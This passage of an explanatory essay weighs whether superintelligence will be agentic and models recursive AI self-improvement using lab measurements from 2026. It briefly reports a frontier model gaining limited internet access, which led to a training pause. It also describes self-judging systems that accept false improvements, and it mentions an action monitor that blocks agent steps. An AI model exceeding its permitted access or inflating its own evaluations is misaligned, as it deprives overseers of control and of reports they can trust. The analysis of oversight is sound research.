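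The calculation assumes that people catch mistakes, but they don't always. Branwen gives the example of chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Reviewers who rely on a system every day can also lose the skill they need to check it.

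But removing people has its own dangers. In August 2012, faulty trading software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Branwen points out that a fast trading firm doesn't have time for many human checks, which makes it harder to step in when something goes wrong.

### Consumer agents and the pressure for autonomy

By late 2026, AI agents were spreading quickly among consumers. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through users' connected accounts, without waiting for a request each time. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's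 rival agent, in a month and a half.

This is good evidence that many people want an AI that does things for them. It is weaker evidence that they will give up control, because setting up an account doesn't show which purchases someone lets the agent make alone.

Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to build autonomous agents to continue because human feedback is slow and expensive, both during training and when supervising a finished system. Countries that refuse a useful technology may also lose influence to countries that adopt it. They therefore expect autonomous agents to have the greatest impact, even if ASI doesn't strictly need agency.

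A forecaster can consistently give a high probability that most ASIs will be agents and a much lower one that every ASI has to be. Agents could be widely built without being necessary, though people often confuse the two claims, and tools won't necessarily win just because agents aren't necessary. Most new cars in the United States have automatic gearboxes because drivers prefer them, even though manual cars can also reach the motorway. Similarly, ten million Muse accounts are evidence about what people want to use, but they don't show whether an oracle could be equally intelligent.

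### The case for stopping short

Some people accept that the pressure is strong and want governments or companies to resist it. Aguirre thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. A protein-folding program has the intelligence without the other two. The combination would also let AI replace people completely, so companies that want to cut labour costs have a strong reason to build it.

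He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, which governments could enforce because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Developers whose systems had all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would have some legal protection. In the example of the $2,000 mistakes, strict liability would make the company count the whole cost and keep its reviewer.

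Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has argued since November 2025 for "humanist superintelligence", by which he means systems with limited autonomy that far exceed people in particular domains, such as medicine. Microsoft had reported a result of this kind in June 2025. Its diagnostic system worked through 304 difficult published cases by asking questions and choosing tests, and the best version diagnosed about 85% correctly. A group of 21 doctors averaged 20%, although they worked without colleagues or reference books. The system acted only through text, and the test results came from written case records.

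A system that is superhuman only in medicine isn't an ASI, so Suleyman's proposal can't refute the fifth premise. The proposal matters more for the competition claim, because if separate systems for medicine, chemistry and engineering provided most of the benefits of an ASI, customers would have less reason to demand a general autonomous system. But a company that wanted to replace its whole staff would still want all three of Aguirre's properties in one system.

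## Testing whether agents can improve AI itself

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is something clever people do, so if a machine were cleverer than any person, it could design a better machine than any person could. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

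Today's version of the argument is that an AI that could do AI research without help, from idea to tested result, could improve its successor. The successor would be a better researcher, so it could improve the next system by more, and so on. A system that only answers questions would have to wait for people at every step and fall further and further behind.

If the sixth premise is true, agents will probably help to create the first ASI, but that ASI might not be an agent itself. Just as welding robots build cars that can't weld, a team of research agents could build an oracle, a predictor that only answers questions.

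People also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Conitzer asks whether the term applies if AI speeds up the work while people still do some of the steps, and thinks this already seems to be happening. Under a stricter definition, AI would do everything except supply the hardware and approve its own proposals.

Conitzer also ran a small test as an ordinary user, asking an AI to train the largest language model it could with the resources it had. The AI trained a small model from scratch after a single prompt that gave no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, as one would expect with so little computing power. The test shows that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model, but not that it can invent a better successor.

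### Does each round go faster than the last?

A simple model shows when improvement would speed up. Let "software" mean how much useful AI work developers can get from a fixed number of chips, and let $r$ be the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to how good its software is.

To double the research total from one unit to two, the AI has to do one more unit of work. The next doubling, from two units to four, takes two units, so there is twice as much to do. But the software is now $2^r$ times as good, so the AI works $2^r$ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

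$$\frac{2}{2^{r}} = 2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the last one. If $r$ is 1.2, this is 0.87, and progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.7, it is 1.23, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. If the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes three months in the first case and eight years in the second. These are doublings of the research total. For doublings of the software itself, the factors are 0.89 and 1.35, and the dividing line is still at $r = 1$.

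When $r$ is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They expect that in any real system, limits would slow the growth long before it became infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The model can therefore help predict whether progress will start to accelerate, but not how far it will go.

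Nobody knows $r$ precisely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last, and at the top, each takes about a sixth as long. So the median doesn't show that progress will accelerate.

Researchers estimate $r$ largely from history, by comparing improvements in algorithms with the growth in research effort. But the computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose software doubled 1.2 times whenever both inputs doubled, and computing power accounts for 40% of that improvement. Doubling research labour alone would then produce only 0.72 doublings, which moves the estimate of $r$ from above 1 to below 1.

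### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could substitute for computing power. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The same data support opposite conclusions about whether computing power would hold back AI research, depending on how large experiments must be for researchers to learn about frontier models.

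OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In a survey the company reported in November, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that researchers see computing power as scarcer than staff, although answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence.

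Estimates of how faster labour would affect AI progress also differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed, which Redwood takes to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast as normal. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, making researchers four times as fast would speed up progress 1.8 times on Redwood's guess but only 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate.

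### A loop with people inside it

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a more general model that separates the strength of the feedback from the autonomy of the AI. It works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
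- $\chi$, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and all the other steps on the way to the next system.
- $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1. In the simple model, $a$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is $1/r$, so Burtsev's number is $\chi r$. With an $r$ of 1.2, at least 83% of each gain would have to get through for improvements to grow from round to round. If only 60% did, the number would be 0.72.

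Closure is distinct from autonomy. $\chi$ can be high even when people take part in every round, if they quickly evaluate and adopt the AI's good ideas, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system whose ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model. This is a serious problem for the argument that self-improvement requires an agent, because an oracle working with an efficient laboratory could in principle cross the threshold before an agent does. But human review can become a bottleneck as the number of ideas grows, and then removing people would raise $\chi$.

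The model also implies a limit on how fast self-improvement can go. An improvement helps with further research only after developers have built it into a working system. However much computing power they add, an initial gain can multiply by at most $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ in each development cycle. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can multiply by at most 1.44 in a year. Once research was moving quickly, a shorter cycle would help more than extra chips.

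Finally, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7 on their own, and improvements at either one also help the other with a strength of 0.4. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress across the two feeds on itself. Someone who studies only one company can therefore miss it.

### Code, data and division of labour

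How much autonomy an AI needs for self-improvement depends on what it improves. Genewein and colleagues distinguish several mechanisms, and Buteau summarises three of them under their biological names. In genotypic improvement, AI writes better designs and training code. In memetic improvement, it produces better training data. In sociogenic improvement, AI systems specialise and divide the work among themselves.

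Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) is an early example of the search for better code. A language model received some of the best programs so far and wrote a new variation. An automatic scorer ran the variation, and an ordinary program kept it if it scored well. FunSearch used this loop on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions it found 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The search improved the collection of programs but did not train the language model.

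AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applied a similar method to AI development itself. It made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini also wrote AlphaEvolve's variations, so an AI was helping to improve its own line of models. The gain was very small, since halving the training time would take about 69 such savings in a row.

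AlphaEvolve is an agent in the thin sense, and its developers call it one. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the search needed no long-term goal or access to the outside world. This kind of improvement needs a lot of trial and error but very little autonomy. It works only where a computer can score the result, so it is much better at speeding up a calculation than at deciding which research direction will matter in two years.

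Improving the data may require even less agency. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. Developers can train a new model to give these majority answers on its first attempt, then repeat the process. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), covers many methods, including a related one called STaR, which has a model generate chains of reasoning, filters them and trains the model on the ones that remain. An oracle could do all of this, as it only has to answer questions while its developers run the training. The gain can disappear if the errors aren't independent, because most attempts may then give the same wrong answer, which the next model will learn.

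Division of labour comes closest to requiring agents. When many copies of an AI write code, run experiments and check one another, each has to act on what the others have done. But the Bun rewrite showed that such copies can work in short sessions on a plan that a person directs. People could also carry out an oracle's suggestions at each step, though much more slowly. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, more work than its staff could have done by hand. This is good evidence that agents are useful for AI research, but weaker evidence that no other arrangement could eventually reach the same results.

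### How to tell whether a change is an improvement

A self-improving system has to judge its own changes correctly, or it will keep the wrong ones. This is hard even with an automatic score. Suppose a system tests 100 changes that make no difference, and luck typically moves each score up or down by one point. The best of them will appear about 2.5 points better than the original. If the system adopts that change and reports the score, it has recorded progress that wouldn't show up in a fresh test.

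Research results often can't be scored automatically, so systems use another model as the judge, and the judge can be wrong in the same way as the system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same. They also cite a study of robot skills in which the system kept making changes that passed its tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task the skills were for.

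Careful testing can reduce these errors. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were false improvements, and a stricter procedure cut this to zero. But stricter tests take more time and computing power. A training method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so settling whether an idea works can require a full training run lasting months. If each idea depends on the last result and each test takes three months, a laboratory can try only four ideas in sequence a year, however fast its AI is. Chemistry and medicine have a similar waiting problem, but in AI research more efficient training could shorten the wait.

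Chen and colleagues audited the evidence for self-improvement in 114 studies available by October 2026, including 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. A study can make a claim about the product, that the final system is better than the first one, or about the process, such as that the gains can be repeated or that the system has become better at making improvements.

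Most of the 90 studies offered some evidence for the first claim, but only 60% tested their final system on tasks that hadn't influenced any earlier choice. Only 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, so many of the reported gains could be due to luck.

Good's argument depends most on the claim that the improver itself, meaning whatever proposes, evaluates and selects changes, gets better. Liu and colleagues also stress that a system can become much better at its tasks without becoming better at improving itself. To test the claim, researchers can give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then see which produces the better successor. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only four made this one.

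The audit covers published research, and the systems inside leading companies are much more powerful, so it doesn't show that self-improvement fails. But the large number of papers on self-improvement doesn't prove that AI already improves its own ability to improve, because most of them don't show this.

### What the companies measured in 2026

Three leading developers published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research, and each measured something different.

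OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. In September, it said that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long it would have taken a person, and that the analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

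This is fast progress, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without the agents getting any better. Researchers may also have started to assign harder tasks, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

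OpenAI's September figures also show that the agents still needed human direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had required at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much AI contributes to the company's research instead of counting successes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5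 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI led or collaborated in more than 90% of it, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude rated its own contribution, which is a weakness, though Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Even if the ratings are right, leading 26% of the work doesn't mean making research 26% faster. If that 26% had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, the whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Claude might also lead mostly routine tasks, or speed up work that it doesn't lead.

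Google DeepMind reported finding no significant effect on progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

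The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). Perhaps something changed in those weeks, but he may simply have been using the term in the looser sense Conitzer describes, in which AI helps people build the next model. The October report is better evidence because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

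### Has AI progress actually sped up?

A steep rise in capability doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing about three times as effective. Together, these trends increase effective computing roughly tenfold a year, and they began long before AI could do research.

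Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its capability index grew 90% faster after April 2024. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People developed those models, mostly before agents could do much research. The second premise, about learning by trial and error, explains this acceleration better than the sixth does.

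The evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress is stronger for 2026. METR studied Anthropic from August to October, using internal data, unreleased models' benchmark scores and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

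METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in compute might explain the strong performance of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's assessment is the best published evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress. But METR found that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

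OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) added another kind of data, the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction normally takes more computing power than the last.

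The remarkable fall could have come from better data, new algorithms from human researchers, AI-assisted research or some combination of these. OpenAI said an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests the company doesn't think it has already arrived. Burtsev points out that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, which can also begin before anyone notices faster progress. To distinguish self-amplification from rapid progress alone, researchers would have to measure whether the gains from AI assistance grow from one development cycle to the next.

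Asking individuals how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said that AI made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Greater speed doesn't always add equal value. For example, a researcher who makes three times as many charts doesn't learn three times as much. People can also misjudge their speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

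AI has improved a great deal since then, which has made the experiment difficult to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR believed AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

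### Counting code as research

The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, though the two are often confused. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. But METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up by a factor of about two. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had produced no significant acceleration.

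Suppose a project takes ten days of programming and 20 days of planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If programming becomes 45 times as fast, the project still takes just over 20 days, so the whole project is only about 1.5 times as fast. More code can also mean longer programs, or experiments that nobody would have thought worth doing before. OpenAI warns about its own figures that the amount of code is easy to measure but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

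A better measure would compare the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance before and after laboratories adopted research agents, adjusting for the number of researchers. It wouldn't improve just because an agent wrote longer programs.

### What autonomy costs

More autonomy can also slow research when developers have to stop and repair their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after one gained limited internet access.

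That pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. Even if all progress had stopped both times, the company would have lost about 7% of a year. With the same pauses, a company whose agents doubled its pace would still have made about 1.86 times the normal progress.

The actual loss was probably smaller because computing power can move to other work. When OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline. The restrictions delayed the most capable models, which matter most for an ASI forecast, but left few chips idle.

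Routine supervision can interrupt research even less. Anthropic's monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. We can learn little from that rate about how many harmful actions the system missed, but it shows that checking every action doesn't have to stop research every few minutes.

So far, these setbacks are too small to cancel the advantage of using agents, but a much longer interruption could. If agents doubled a company's rate of progress but a serious accident or a new law stopped its research for six months of the year, the company would make only as much progress that year as it would have without agents.
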